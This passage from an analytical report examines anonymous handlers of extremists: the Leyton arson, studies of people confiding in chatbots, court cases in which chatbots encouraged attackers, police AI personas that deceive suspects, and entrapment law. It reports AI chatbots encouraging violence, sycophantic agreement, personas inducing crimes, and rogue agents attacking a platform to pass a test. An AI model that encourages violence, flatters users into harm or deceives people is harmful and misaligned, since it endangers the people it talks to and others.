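Tucker notes that the court papers do not make clear how close the men came to carrying out an attack. Some might have backed out before they met. If Proper's mother had said nothing and the group had fallen apart over who was paying for equipment, there would probably be no public record of it.

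### The fire in Leyton

In all these cases, the recruits shared or appeared to share a cause with the people they trusted. Other people have committed serious crimes for anonymous accounts mainly because they expected to be paid.

On the night of 20 March 2024, two men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, while a third waited in a car. The companies there delivered aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and endangered people in nearby flats. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) explain how the men came to be there.

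The Wagner Group, a Russian military company that Britain had banned as a terrorist organisation, commissioned the attack. A pro-Wagner Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers had published at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to act against Ukraine's supporters. The advertisements gave an account called "Privet Bot" as the contact (*privet* is Russian for "hi"). Despite the name, nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that software wrote the messages.

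Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, joined a Wagner chat channel in June 2023 and was soon in touch with an account called Privet Bot. He had his first target within days of contacting it, according to CNN. Al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia had tested new members for a long time before trusting them with an operation. The people running Privet Bot risked much less than those recruiters if Earl turned out to be a police officer, because he did not know who or where they were.

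Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, whom he knew online. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver through his mother, and a jury later cleared the driver of knowing involvement. Only Earl is known to have dealt with Wagner's accounts before the fire. The men went to the warehouse because someone they knew had asked them.

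Wagner's representatives thought the job had been done clumsily and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves said he had been promised £8,000, and Mensah said he had been offered £20,000. According to LBC, the court heard that the arsonists never received their money.

The accounts then directed Earl to a Russian dissident in London, and he began planning to kidnap the man and attack his businesses. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. The judge sentenced him to 17 years in custody and six more on licence, and observed that no Russian national had risked capture.

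Handlers have continued to use similar methods. Burrows (2026), in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*, describes arson attacks in London on property connected to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. The arsonist went to prison, but the Russian-speaking handler who organised the attacks, known as "El Money", got away.

### Pay, ignorance and small first jobs

LBC reports that Earl's lawyer told the court he was "easy meat" for Wagner and saw the world through the "prism of online gaming". The judge did not accept that Earl had been groomed. She found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his stated support for Russia might have been role play.

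Money can attract people who would never join an extremist movement and may never have seen its warnings about informants. But it does not explain why they believed they would be paid. Reeves and Mensah were both willing to discuss a second job after Wagner failed to pay them for the first. The judge allowed that Reeves might have been trying to trick Earl into paying him what he thought he was owed. An unpaid debt can evidently keep someone talking to a person he has good reason to distrust.

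Not knowing the employer probably mattered more for the men at the end of the chain. Apart from Earl, none of those involved in the fire knew at the time that the warehouse had been chosen because of Ukraine. Reeves said someone online had told him that the target was a "bad person". The judge ruled that the crime still had a terrorist connection. She compared the men to a burglar hired to steal a locked case. If the case holds medicine that someone urgently needs, the theft is more serious, even if the burglar didn't know what was inside.

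The decision rule shows how this kind of ignorance could help a recruiter. Suppose one of the men thought of the job as damaging an empty building and put the loss from being caught at twice his fee. He would accept if he thought the chance of a trap was below 33%. If he had foreseen the sentences of eight to ten years that the three men received, and put the loss at 20 times the fee, he would have accepted only if he thought the chance was below about 5%. He would mostly have misjudged the penalty for arson, since the judge said that the terrorist connection added only moderately to their sentences.

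By then, however, Reeves knew that Wagner was behind the requests and boasted about it to a friend, so ignorance cannot explain what happened next. Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, also knew whom Earl was working for and agreed a price of £25,000 to arrange an attack on one of the dissident's businesses. He later claimed that he had been misleading Earl to get a refund for some bad drugs. A jury convicted Evans of failing to tell the authorities what he knew.

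People may also follow a handler they have never met because the first job is small, and a recent German case fits this explanation better than Leyton does. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart sentenced a 30-year-old Ukrainian to one year and three months in prison for spying for Russia and helping to prepare possible sabotage. *Arbejdede for Rusland* (Børding, 2026) reports that a middleman from Russian-occupied Mariupol had asked him to send two parcels to Ukraine, each with car parts and a GPS tracker inside. The court believed that the organisers were looking for opportunities for later sabotage, according to *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* (The Jerusalem Post).

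Mailing car parts is much easier to agree to than arson. The person doing it sees little risk, and if he is paid, he has some reason to trust the next request. But the court acquitted two other men and rejected the prosecution's claim that the three had planned arson attacks in Germany, so the third might never have gone further. Earl's first job was to burn down a warehouse, so small first jobs may help a handler but aren't necessary.

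Personal ties explain more of what happened in Leyton. One man was willing to work for an anonymous account, and he soon recruited five others through friends and acquaintances. Even if nearly everyone distrusts strangers online, a handler who persuades one person can reach others through that person's friends, including people who would never have answered the advertisement.

The advertisement may have had a tiny success rate. If 50 of the channel's 500,000 subscribers had offered their services, the rate would have been one in 10,000. Some of those who ignored it may have reasonably suspected a trap, since intelligence services can also pose as recruiters. Others presumably didn't want to commit crimes for Russia. Court records include only people who said yes and were caught.

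Case reports may also leave out handlers who succeeded. Counter Terrorism Policing, the British police network that investigated the Leyton fire, found Earl's messages to Wagner on his phone. If he had lost the phone, detectives might have seen the fire as the work of a few local men. Ten days after the Leyton attack, someone set fire to a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the same companies.

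## Experiments and cases: whether people confide in an AI

As far as anyone knows, people ran the accounts that guided Abdulkader, Lutchman and Earl. An extremist who knows he is talking to an AI system has the usual reasons to suspect it if he thinks of it as a stranger. But he may tell it things he keeps from everyone he knows if he sees it as a private tool, like a diary.

### Disclosure to machines

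Psychologists studied whether people confide in an AI well before ChatGPT. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published an experiment in which a "virtual human", an animated figure on a screen, interviewed people the way a clinic interviews arriving patients. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that 239 adults took part. The researchers told half the participants that a computer controlled the figure and the other half that a person did.

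People who thought they were talking only to a computer disclosed more and reported significantly less fear of doing so. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging", according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Lucas told the university news site USC Today that people will admit different things in person than they will anonymously.

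Both groups faced an animated figure, so it was the belief that no human was listening, rather than the technology itself, that made people more willing to confide. A plotter who suspects that an officer is behind an AI system, or will read its logs later, lacks that belief, so the experiment gives no reason to expect him to open up.

In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, a later study by the same group, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) interviewed American service members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. They had more to lose than patients who risk embarrassment, because many soldiers hide psychological problems for fear of the stigma and the effect on their military records. These soldiers reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger sample showed a difference in the same direction, but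 it fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison with the anonymous form suggests that a responsive interviewer draws out more than anonymity does. Still, the soldiers knew that researchers had set up the interview, and they didn't risk prison by reporting symptoms, as a plotter would by revealing a plot.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that appeared to remember the user with one that started each conversation as a stranger. Participants whose first conversation was about their feelings were more comfortable opening up to the stranger, which seemed more anonymous and less judgmental. This difference disappeared when the first conversation was about facts. Unfamiliarity can therefore make people more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, at least when they know it comes from a university.

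*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) found less difference between what people tell machines and what they tell other people. It analysed 606 recorded answers from three experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker, on subjects such as money, relationships and health, and raised much the same themes with all three. But the questions were mild, and people with nothing serious to hide have little reason to treat the three listeners differently.

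People who are familiar with AI chatbots also seem more willing to confide in them. In a survey about sensitive health topics, *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who had neither heard of nor used AI chatbots were less willing to disclose things to one than people who had used them (b = −0.25, the estimated difference on the willingness scale). The gap was smaller for people who had heard of chatbots but not used them (b = −0.17). Using chatbots may make people more open with them, or open people may be more likely to use them. In either case, people would not automatically trust an unknown AI agent as much as a product they use every day.

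Some people want company from a chatbot more than information. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship. Among people who used it this way, those who disclosed more about themselves tended to have lower well-being. The study cannot establish whether the chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people confided more. But the findings fit the earlier point that an isolated plotter may value a contact's company for its own sake.

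### Messages labelled as AI

A rogue AI agent might admit to being an AI, so it also matters whether people discount what an AI tells them. They seem not to in political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, others saw a label crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

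In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin et al., 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a language model that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

These experiments are better evidence about how people respond to arguments than about how they respond to offers. A reader can judge an argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, but an offer of materials for an attack is worthless if it comes from the police, however sensible it sounds.

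### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. For more than three weeks he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) goes through their conversations by date.

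Chail joined the app on 2 December. Three days later he told Sarai, the chatbot, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He had bought the crossbow on 9 November and told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan early that year, to avenge the 1919 massacre in Amritsar. Some of the chatbot's replies encouraged the attack, but on 11 December it replied that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered "the woman" telling him this. He had a motive to present his surrender as a change of heart, and an officer was pointing a taser at him when he surrendered.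 But if he was telling the truth, the chatbot also helped to stop the attack.

In a journal, Chail wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, the chatbot. He thought it was unlikely to call the police. He also described telling a horse in a field what he was planning.

But he did not think of Sarai as a tool. He told doctors that the app might be an angel, and he hoped to be united with Sarai after death. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him, thought he had been having a first episode of psychosis and that his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. His case is therefore a poor guide to how most extremists would treat an AI, although Aziz's findings on mental illness suggest he is less unusual among people who end up in court.

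### Three teenagers in Singapore

Singapore's Internal Security Department can detain people or restrict their activities without a trial. In three recent cases there, teenagers used chatbots, each in a different way.

Singapore's Internal Security Department detained a 17-year-old Islamic State supporter in September 2024, less than a month before he planned to stab people near his home. According to the department's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* (2025), he had used an AI chatbot to write an oath of allegiance to the group and a declaration of armed jihad. His family and friends did not know about his plans, and he recited the oath alone in his room. The oath, excerpted in the department's *Issuance of Order of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2024), names the Islamic State's spokesman as the new emir, a mistake that a real recruiter would probably have caught.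 The teenager seems to have used the chatbot as a ghostwriter, which did not require him to trust it much.

The second, also 17, was a far-right extremist who wanted to shoot Muslims at five mosques. The department detained him in March 2025. He had asked an AI chatbot for information about ammunition, but that does not mean he told it about his attack plans. The Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Orders under Internal Security Act (ISA)* (2025) states that he told nobody about them because he feared arrest.

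Yet he approached several strangers online in search of a gun, including a man who claimed to make them in the United States. He dropped one purchase when the seller asked for a deposit. One of these strangers could easily have been an undercover agent, so his fear of arrest evidently limited what he told people more than whom he contacted.

The third teenager, a girl, came closest to trusting an unknown machine. In July 2023 she pledged allegiance to the Islamic State through what the department calls an "ISIS chatbot". She had learned that she needed to take the oath before she could marry a fighter, and after taking it she regarded herself as a member. She was 15 when the department restricted her activities in February 2025. The department's accounts do not identify who ran the bot or establish that it used AI, and many bots on messaging services only send prepared replies.

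She apparently treated the bot as an official channel of the group, much as forum users treated al-Qaeda's media centre. Anyone could have set up the bot, including an intelligence service. But she was a child who admitted taking the group's claims "at face value", and the bot asked her for a pledge, not for help with an attack.

The department wrote in 2025 that it had no indication that anyone had used AI in an attack plot in Singapore, but described AI as an emerging feature of how young people there became radicalised. None of the three cases is evidence that a chatbot recruited someone or directed an attack.

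### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

The most extensive record of an attacker confiding in a commercial chatbot comes from Canada. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then attacked a secondary school. She killed eight people altogether and wounded 27 before killing herself. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones* found she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months.

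A court filing from December 2026 quotes the conversations at length. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the conversations went on for more than a year, and some of the chatbot's replies encouraged her fantasies. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government, who are suing OpenAI, made the filing and chose which passages to quote. But OpenAI has confirmed that it banned her first account in June 2025 for violating its rules on violence.

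She then used a second account. The filing alleges that she told the chatbot why she had lost the first one and went on discussing mass murder for several months. She therefore knew that the company could detect such conversations, so it is hard to argue that she confided in ChatGPT only because she thought nobody could see. She may have concluded from the ban that the worst the company would do was close her account, which would make C small in the decision rule.

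American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police. If the charge is true, Van Rootselaar trusted a person she knew online with the same secret she shared with ChatGPT. Her openness with ChatGPT would then reflect a general willingness to talk about killing people more than a preference for confiding in machines.

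The Florida case is less clear. Phoenix Ikner, the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, had also used ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chats (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting (Fortune, 2026). In its defense against a separate lawsuit, the company argued that it could not have known what Ikner was planning (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

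OpenAI has an obvious interest in making that argument. But if it is right, Ikner may have asked questions without revealing why, as people do with a search engine. A chat log can be useful to prosecutors even if the user never meant to confide in anyone.

Neither attacker is known to have belonged to an organised extremist group. Members of such groups warn one another about informants, but a teenager planning a school shooting may never hear such a warning.

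### What companies report to the police

A commercial chatbot is less private than a diary. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, quotes OpenAI's published description of what it does when users appear to be planning to harm others. OpenAI's systems send these users' conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

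Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered contacting the Canadian police about Van Rootselaar in 2025 but decided not to because her activity did not meet the threshold. About two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

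The company had since relaxed its criteria, she wrote, because someone may be dangerous without discussing the details of an attack with a chatbot. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's own threat specialists urged it to report the account holder in 2025 and that the company refused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police.

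A plotter who relied on the earlier practice could now be badly wrong about his chances. But the decision rule depends on what he believes, and few people read a company's letters to ministers. Publicity about the lawsuits may do more to make users cautious, though it could make some of them less cautious, since the best-known story is about a company that did not call the police.

Even if a company reports nothing, the police can obtain the conversations later. Chail's chats helped the court reconstruct his state of mind, and Florida's prosecutors studied Ikner's. That risk matters little to someone who does not expect to stand trial. Chail expected to die at Windsor, Van Rootselaar killed herself, and both of the 17-year-olds in Singapore planned to die in their attacks. They had reason to fear being discovered before they attacked, but not having their chats used in court. People who plan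 to survive have more to lose by confiding in a chatbot, so these cases may make extremists in general look more careless than they are.

Some extremists have warned one another about AI services. Tech Against Terrorism (2023), an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, reported in *Early terrorist experimentation with generative artificial intelligence services* that a technical support group for Islamic State sympathisers had published a guide to using AI tools securely. The guide's existence suggests that the group distrusted the companies behind the tools but thought AI too useful to give up. How many supporters read it is unknown. The Singaporean teenager who had a chatbot write his oath was careful in other ways but still gave an AI provider, commercial or otherwise, a text that incriminated him.

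### Who started the conversation

Chail, Van Rootselaar and Ikner all opened a well-known product themselves, so they had no reason to think that the police had sent it to them in particular. But the man in the chat group has to ask why an unknown account picked him. If the account told him it was an AI that nobody controlled, he would have to work out whether that was true as well as whether the offer was genuine.

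Participants in the disclosure experiments did not face that problem, because Lucas and her colleagues told them that the interviewer was automated, and they had little reason to doubt a university. Nobody could give a plotter the same assurance about a rogue AI agent. The finding that people open up when they believe no human is listening may therefore hold for an ordinary chatbot but not for a rogue agent, even if both run on the same model.

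The cases are also a skewed sample, as sting cases are, because plotters who did not confide left no record. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. With that many users, some will be future attackers even if most plotters avoid chatbots.

A better test would have an unknown account write to people first, claim to be an independent AI and offer something that could get them into trouble. None of these experiments did that. Researchers could try a harmless version on volunteers, with a small fine as the penalty instead of prison, but they could hardly offer real extremists help with an attack to see who would accept. The police can make such offers, within the limits set by the courts.

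## Police practice: AI personas, decoy platforms and fake recruiters

Some American police forces have already paid for software that uses AI to write to suspects as an invented person, known as an AI persona. The personas on record all pretend to be human, and there is no public record of a police force or intelligence service presenting one as a rogue AI agent.

### Overwatch

The best-documented system is Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue sells to police departments near the Mexican border. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, published in April 2025, draws on contracts, internal documents and a sales presentation obtained through public records requests. It describes AI personas that chat with suspects and gather intelligence on them. The intended targets include suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college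 protesters" and "radicalized" activists, who may have committed no crime.

Each persona has a detailed life story. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes Jason, a shy 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent, and a 25-year-old woman from Michigan who speaks her Yemeni parents' dialect of Arabic. In Gambetta's terms, such a life story is a set of statements about marks, not the marks themselves, and a language model can produce as many of these statements as the police want.

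Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract, according to the political news site Liberty Nation. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant for preventing human trafficking. The county was to get round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media and up to 50 personas for three kinds of investigation. If the county used all 50, each cost at most $7,200. Criminal Legal News puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars but does not explain the higher figure.

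404 Media found that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024. The county's sheriff also reported none after six months of use, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. The lack of arrests is weak evidence that the personas failed, because the stings in Aziz's data lasted ten months on average, so six months may have been too short, and the police may have wanted intelligence more than arrests. A better test would be how many people replied to a persona and how long they kept talking, but neither figure is public.

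Even the county's elected supervisors learned little. When Supervisor Kevin Cavanaugh asked for an explanation, the chief deputy said he could not go into detail because the methods were essentially trade secrets. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, Koebler published his correspondence with the county about its records. The county gave him emails in August and September 2024, and he complained that sales presentations and attachments were missing. Officials asked which attachments he meant and closed the request after receiving no answer.

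Police were posing as activists online before they had AI tools to help. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes a Facebook account that the Memphis police ran in the name of "Bob Smith", a fictional protester, to connect with local activists. According to the article, AI makes this tactic more convincing, cheaper and easier to use on a large scale.

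### A plan to recruit spies with AI

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to use AI personas on a much larger scale. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) proposes that the personas help recruit human sources, who secretly pass information to an intelligence service. SCSP based the proposal on its own research and on workshops with intelligence experts, lawyers and people from AI companies.

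It opens with a story set in 2028. An AI system notices that a foreign researcher seems unhappy at work and suggests making contact. A case officer (an intelligence officer who recruits and manages sources) approves, and the system starts chatting with the researcher on a technical message board under an assumed identity. When the researcher offers a secure way to stay in touch, the officer takes over and arranges to meet in person. An AI model wrote this story, so it illustrates what SCSP has in mind but isn't evidence that the method would work.

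SCSP expects one system to hold hundreds of such conversations at once. Most of its examples involve foreign officials and scientists, but it also suggests a persona could pose as an "ideological comrade" to recruit an extremist. SCSP wants people to make the key decisions, including whom to target, whether to recruit someone and whether to give a source a dangerous task. The system would log every message, and a named officer would be responsible for what it did.

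Some of these checks could be cursory. An officer with 200 conversations to review in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to approve a recruitment pitch, but a court deciding whether the state had induced a crime would also want to know about the weeks of small talk before the pitch.

SCSP is unsure how much of a source's recruitment an AI can handle. It writes that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, yet it expects targets to see the AI as an understanding friend. It warns that a source who discovers he has risked his life for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Handing over to a human officer before the riskiest steps would reduce these problems but not remove them.

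Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, wrote *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) for a journal that the CIA publishes. Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* (2026) summarises his argument that in-person meetings and other old methods of espionage could become important again as AI makes text messages and video calls less reliable. If extremists draw the same conclusion, fewer of them will be willing to do anything serious online, where AI personas operate.

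Computer scientists have shown that AI personas can at least keep up conversations with criminals. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system with 37 invented victims, which talk to real scammers for long periods, move with them between platforms and send matching selfies. *The Imitation Game* (2025) describes a system that finds illicit channels, identifies the people behind them and chats with them live. But scammers make their living by talking to strangers, whereas a plotter who fears informants has good reason to ignore them.

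### ANOM, NexFundAI and the FSB's fake recruiters

Governments have used more elaborate false identities than a single persona, and three cases suggest what makes one convincing.

In 2018 American authorities shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. An informant who had been developing a rival service, ANOM, offered it to the FBI, which ran it secretly with help from the Australian police. Investigators received a copy of every message. By the time the police revealed the operation in June 2021, criminals had bought more than 12,000 ANOM phones and sent about 27 million messages. Police forces around the world had by then made more than 800 arrests.

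ANOM was a decoy platform, like the jihadist forums that intelligence services ran, but its users had better reasons to trust it. The informant supplied phones to distributors whom criminals already knew, and satisfied customers recommended them. A trafficker who asked an accomplice about ANOM would have received a sincere but mistaken endorsement. After the authorities moved against Sky Global, a competing phone company, in early 2021, many of its customers switched to ANOM.

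For its next well-known deception, in 2024, the FBI created NexFundAI, a company that claimed to combine finance with artificial intelligence, and a cryptocurrency token to go with it. Agents posing as the token's promoters dealt with firms that allegedly offered to trade it back and forth so that it would look popular. In October 2024 prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies in this and related cases, and one of the firms, CLS Global, later pleaded guilty. The firms were selling market manipulation as a service, so they expected new clients with new tokens. The sting did not depend on AI, despite the company's name.

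Russia's security service, the FSB, has reportedly posed as recruiters for Russian units fighting for Ukraine, such as the Freedom of Russia Legion. Russian defence lawyers and independent journalists have described cases in which people who tried to join these units were writing to Russian agents. In March 2025 the security company Silent Push described a group of websites that imitated the CIA, the Legion and other organisations and asked visitors for personal details. The company judged that Russian intelligence was probably behind them. The FSB does not publish accounts of its stings, so outsiders rely on defence lawyers, reporters and technical traces.

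In all three cases, the fake resembled something the targets knew to be real. Encrypted phone companies did serve criminals, new tokens do hire trading firms, and the Legion does recruit Russians. The people who contacted the Legion's imitators were also looking for a recruiter, much as Abdulkader and Lutchman sought handlers in the Islamic State. A persona that wrote to strangers unprompted would have neither advantage.

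### Posing as a rogue AI agent

A plotter contacted by a self-described rogue AI sees only messages, which an officer could be typing or a model could be writing under an officer's supervision. If a model wrote them, the claim to be an AI would be true, and the only lie would be about who controlled it.

Posing as a rogue AI would save the police some work, because the persona would not need a childhood, a home town or a reason for refusing to meet. It might also draw out people who would confide in a machine but not in a person, though only if they believed the contact was an AI.

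A plotter might well doubt an offer of help from a rogue AI. There is no documented case of a rogue agent making such an offer to extremists, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. The FSB could copy the Legion's recruitment pages, while an officer posing as a rogue AI would have no original to copy. The plotter would find it harder to notice the officer's mistakes, because nobody knows how a real one would behave, but would also have less reason to take the offer seriously.

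Displays of ability would do little to help the plotter tell a real rogue agent from a police persona. Fluent writing in ten languages or instant answers at any hour may suggest that the sender is an AI, but police forces can buy AI too, so these signs would be about as common among police personas as among real rogue agents.

If the sting were to end with a fake bomb, the persona would also need someone to deliver it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent with a credit card and access to a labour-hire platform could pay people to do things for it. A courier would therefore fit the persona's story, and could be an undercover officer. But the plotter would then be dealing with a human stranger again, and could distrust him for the usual reasons.

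### Catching plotters and spreading doubt

A police service that posed as a rogue AI could aim to catch particular people or to make extremists doubt every AI that wrote to them. Publicity would help spread doubt but make it harder to catch anyone.

For more than two years, the FBI needed ANOM's customers to believe the phones were safe so that it could collect their messages. An FBI affidavit also gave a longer-term aim of shaking confidence in the whole encrypted phone industry. The announcement in June 2021 advanced that aim but ended ANOM's usefulness for collecting messages. A police persona posing as a rogue AI would probably follow a similar course, since the first trial would reveal it. The police could then change the persona's name and writing style, but extremists would have heard of the trick.

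A few impostors would be enough to deter a careful plotter. Suppose 20 real rogue agents were offering materials to extremists, and the police added one persona that nobody could tell from the others. The chance of a trap would be 1 in 21, or about 5%, which is the threshold for accepting materials in the earlier example. A second persona would push the chance above that threshold, so a careful plotter should refuse.

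This works only if he knows the impostors exist. A government could announce that it was running such personas without running any, since extremists have no way to count them. An announcement would also cost less than a system like Overwatch. But at present there may be no rogue agents for extremists to avoid. If so, a campaign against such agents could at most confirm what many extremists already suspect about strangers, and it could give some of them the idea of looking for a rogue agent.

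For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), a participant who works against online abuse wrote a story about another way to spread doubt. In the story, a police officer asks an AI system how to disrupt a terrorist cell that is working on a biological weapon. The system suggests using faked audio to convince the members that someone has infiltrated their group, and the plan prevents an attack.

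In the story the cell gives up, but a real cell might expel the wrong person, bring its attack forward or harm a suspected informant, who could be innocent. Fear of infiltration made jihadist forums less useful to their members, but those members were mostly talking. A cell that already has a weapon may react differently, and a service that caused the panic would share responsibility for what followed.

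### People who would otherwise have done nothing

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that an AI agent may persuade or pay someone to commit a crime they otherwise would not. It cites chatbots that encouraged a teenager to kill his parents and others that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. A police persona with a budget could do the same. The informant in the Newburgh case had to spend a lot of time persuading one reluctant man, while an AI persona could try to persuade thousands of people at once.

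The number of people a persona writes to matters as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose the police have good evidence against 100 people, ten of whom would carry out an attack if left alone. A persona writes to all 100. Half of the ten accept its help, as does one in every 1,000 people who would otherwise have done nothing. The police arrest five real plotters and, most likely, nobody else.

If the persona instead wrote to 100,000 people in extremist groups, including the same ten, it would still catch five real plotters, but it would also draw in about 100 people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The state would have turned about 95% of those arrested into plotters, even though the persona was no more persuasive than before. These figures are invented, but the proportions would be similar wherever real plotters are rare and the police do not choose their targets carefully.

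An AI persona could also encourage violence without being instructed to. Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot reassured him about bringing his attack forward. If the police had been running the chatbot, his lawyers could have argued that the state had encouraged him to attack.

### Model errors and crossed lines

That reply was an example of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, worries about its effect on tools that summarise evidence and draft police reports. Investigators may prefer a tool that confirms their suspicions, and developers may train their tools to please investigators.

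An undercover AI persona that agreed with whatever a suspect wrote might draw out more violent talk than he would have produced with a less enthusiastic listener. If a second AI system then summarised the conversation for detectives, it might agree with them that he was dangerous. The case could then look stronger than it was, even if neither system invented anything.

Criminal Legal News raises the worse possibility that a persona might tell a suspect or a trafficking victim to commit suicide. No such case is known, but one would be hard to discover. The recipient would not know that the police had sent the message, and a department that had never explained Overwatch to its own county board might not disclose what had happened.

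Agencies could also end up investigating one another. Liberty Nation asks how the police will know that their bots are not talking to other bots. According to the manual that The Intercept obtained, the FBI was already wasting effort investigating its own false identities when people ran them.

AI personas could make this much more common, because they reply when wary people do not. In the earlier example, an offer to 1,000 extremists brought about 20 replies. If the same forum also contained 20 AI personas from other agencies that replied to every offer, about half the replies would come from the state. Two personas could encourage each other for months, and each agency might record the other's persona as a dangerous suspect.

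Agencies could compare lists of their personas, but intelligence services are reluctant to share cover identities, especially with foreign services. SCSP suggests a different safeguard, a "Digital CI Officer" (CI stands for counterintelligence) who would check each operation for signs of hostile intelligence services. This officer might recognise a Russian persona but could find it harder to anticipate one run by a police department in the next county.

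### Entrapment by an AI persona

Courts would have to decide who was responsible for what the persona wrote. SCSP says the law should treat the AI as an extension of the agency that uses it, so every rule for human officers would also apply to the AI. On that view, if a persona wears down a reluctant man until he commits a crime, the state has induced that crime, even if no officer read the messages.

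The legal result could be different if a real rogue agent sent the same messages. US federal courts generally allow the entrapment defence only when the government or someone working for it induced the crime. A man whom an uncontrolled AI talked into a bombing would not have that defence, however hard the AI had pressed him. His lawyer would need to find out who was behind the account, and the prosecution would have to say whether it was the state.

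Criminal Legal News doubts that the police would always disclose their use of AI personas. It asks whether they would treat personas like confidential informants and not mention that an AI system had produced the lead. It cites a Florida police department that did this with a device for tracking mobile phones.

American law lets the police approach people they don't suspect, so they could lawfully use an AI persona to write to thousands of people. But prosecutors facing an entrapment claim would still have to prove that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Police could use software to repeat the 26-month letter campaign in *Jacobson* with everyone on a mailing list, but writing to more people would not make any one of them more predisposed.

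English judges would probably object sooner, under the tests in *Looseley*. The police would struggle to show reasonable suspicion if a persona tested everyone in a large chat group. They would also struggle to show proper supervision if one officer had to watch hundreds of conversations. Courts in either country would be more likely to accept a persona that waited for someone to propose an attack and then offered him no more than an ordinary opportunity.

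### Charges that fit a machine

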